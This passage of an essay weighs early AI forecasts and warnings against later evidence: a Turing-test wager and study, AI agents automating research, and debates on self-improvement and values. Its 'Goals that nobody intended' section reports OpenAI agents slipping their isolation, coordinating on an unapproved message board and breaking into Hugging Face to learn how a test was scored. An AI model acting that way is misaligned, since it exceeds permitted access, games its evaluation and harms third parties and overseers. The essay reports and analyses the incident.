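Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance at Oxford, had a similar problem when he examined Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022). He discussed a handful of cases in which he thought Yudkowsky had been wrong or too confident, but didn't calculate a score. The cases included the two forecasts in the table, the later of which gave 2008 or 2010 as the most likely date. They also included Yudkowsky's confidence, in the debate with Hanson, that a small project could leap ahead without enormous computing power. Garfinkel concluded that people concerned about AI deferred to Yudkowsky too much.

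The list is fair evidence of overconfidence, but it can't show how often Yudkowsky was right. He was about twenty when he made the two dated forecasts, and he has since disowned the plans behind them. The claim about small projects is more damaging, because he made it when he was older and it resembles what he argues now. Other cases look better for him. In early 2022 he gave AI at least a 16 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano gave it 8 per cent. Two companies' systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. This counts only modestly in Yudkowsky's favour, because he too had thought it unlikely.

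### The wager on the Turing test

Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 has formal rules because he bet on it. In 2002 he and Mitch Kapor, who had founded the software company Lotus, made the first wager administered by the Long Now Foundation. As Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, agreed, the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The rules are in Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*:

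1. Three judges each hold a two-hour text conversation with a computer and with three people, which makes 24 hours of interviews.
2. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human.
3. Each judge also ranks the four from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

Kurzweil wins if a computer meets both conditions before the end of 2029. The people taking part must not have enhanced their intelligence with machines or genetic engineering. Everyone may invent a life story.

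In 2014 the makers of the chatbot Eugene Goostman announced that it had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found it unimpressive and expected a long period of dubious claims.

The evidence is now much better. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges chatted with a model and a person at the same time and decided which was human. In five-minute conversations, they picked GPT-4.5 over the person 73 per cent of the time. In fifteen-minute conversations, a new group picked GPT-5 over the person 59 per cent of the time. The judges picked ELIZA, a 1960s program, only 23 and 17 per cent of the time, respectively, so they were not simply guessing.

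This would not win the bet, because its rules give judges eight times as long as the longer experiment did and let them prepare. Jones and Bergen found that people did best when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried either. The models also needed to be told to imitate an introverted young person who used slang. Without that instruction, people picked GPT-4.5 as the human only 36 per cent of the time.

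The bet remains open, and there is no public record of a test under its full rules. Kurzweil could lose even if machines are intelligent enough. One of the most reliable signs that a witness was human was not knowing something, so a very capable machine would have to pretend to be ignorant.

### Machines that improve machines

Good got the date wrong, but he expected machines to design better machines, and AI systems now do part of that work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates the share of research tasks from staff that OpenAI's agents completed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

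This is evidence for the first step of Good's argument, which had none in 1965, but it doesn't show an intelligence explosion. Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours, and agents can do 46 hours of that work instantly. People still have to do the other 54, so the project goes less than twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, agents would have to do 90 hours of the work. Progress may therefore look modest until agents can do nearly all the work, and then speed up sharply. The figures also don't show whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

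Researchers still disagree about how likely AI is to speed up its own development. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. They discussed whether AI systems could keep improving AI with a fixed supply of computers, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening within three years, because he thought the evidence was too weak to justify a higher figure. Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent, and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would become fully automated in 2027. They disagree less than Hanson and Yudkowsky did in 2008, since both think the chance is high enough that governments need a plan.

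### Goals that nobody intended

The early warnings about goals can also be compared with a large incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had communicated on a message board that the company had not approved. About 700 joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

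Wiener had worried in 1960 that a machine trained on war games would sacrifice the country to win on points. Omohundro had argued that a machine with almost any goal would seek resources that helped it. The agents' behaviour fits both warnings, because information about scoring is a resource that helps an agent get a high score.

The break-in also involved hundreds of agents cooperating, whereas most of the early writers imagined one machine with its own plan. Bostrom feared that a machine with bad goals would behave well until it was strong enough to win, but these agents misbehaved while people could still catch them. That gives developers a chance to learn from the failure, though it is not evidence that a more capable system would misbehave so early.

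Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, blamed the break-in on bad engineering. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong, but OpenAI had let its agents do whatever they wanted and encouraged them. He called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and thought companies talked about catastrophe partly to attract attention and to excuse missed financial targets. Geoffrey Hinton expects machines to surpass people by copying themselves and pooling what the copies learn. Jordan said no step in that argument was credible, but he didn't explain why.

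Jordan may be right about OpenAI's methods, but that hardly counts against the early warnings. Wiener's bottle factory was badly engineered too, and he expected capable people to make such mistakes with machines that worked faster than they could follow. The companies' motives don't show whether the warnings were right either, since Wiener and Good had no product to sell.

Jerry Kaplan, who has worked on AI since the 1970s, is also dismissive. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he said it was "complete and absolute nonsense" to expect machines to come alive, resent their exploitation and wipe out humanity. He compared chatbots to a dog that can bark but not bite, and took agents more seriously. He wanted people to concentrate on nearer problems such as cybersecurity and product liability. His criticism applies to many films and perhaps to Butler's letter,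 but not to the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which do not require a machine to come alive or resent anything.

### What the early figures did not foresee

Moravec expected robots to clean bathrooms by about 2010 and to reason like people only decades later. Instead, machines learned to write essays and prove theorems before they could clean bathrooms. This should have surprised Moravec less than most people, because he had pointed out in the 1980s that chess is easier for machines than seeing and walking, which researchers call Moravec's paradox. Erdil forecasts that in 2027 AI will control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

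Few of the early figures guessed how engineers would build AI. Yudkowsky planned a seed AI that would understand its own design, Solomonoff expected a general theory of problem solving before machines that could read English, and Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the workings of the brain. Developers instead trained neural networks to predict huge amounts of human writing, and the networks became good at many tasks that nobody had programmed them to do. Turing and Good came closer, since Turing wanted to educate a machine like a child and Good favoured artificial neural circuits, but neither proposed training a machine mostly on nearly everything people had published.

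The early figures also tended to imagine that the first powerful machine would belong to one government or project. Instead, the public has used AI at almost every stage of its development. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four steps during 2019 because it worried about misuse, and companies have since sold access to a series of stronger models. Goertzel, who wanted people to learn from early systems before building dangerous ones, came closest to what happened. Public release has let outsiders such as Jones and Bergen study the models, but it has also created a market in which companies compete to release the next model.

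The most disputed evidence about the early warnings comes from language models trained on human writing. A current model can explain why a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces would make nobody happy. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that this counted against Yudkowsky and his colleagues. Many of their examples had depended on how hard it is to describe human values to a machine, yet GPT-4 already gave sensible answers to ordinary moral questions. Developers might therefore use a model's judgment instead of a complete description of human values, which nobody had managed to write.

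Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values but worried that it would not care about them. On this view, a model's good answers show that it understands human values but do not show how it will act when it has other options.

Barnett is right that part of the problem turned out easier than the early writing suggested. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gave readers little reason to expect that a program far short of superintelligence could give sound moral advice. But Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing and caring also has support. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a company whose models can easily explain why people should not break into other people's computers.

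Kokotajlo and Erdil argued about the same thing in November. Patel said they disagreed about how much it matters that current AIs "seem to be pretty nice", when future ones may far outnumber and outthink people. They also discussed whether superintelligence would be more like descendants or invaders. Moravec had predicted that machines would take on human values by growing up in human society, and training on human writing is similar. If the models still behave well as they become more powerful, Moravec will have been closer than Yudkowsky to the truth about where machines get their values.
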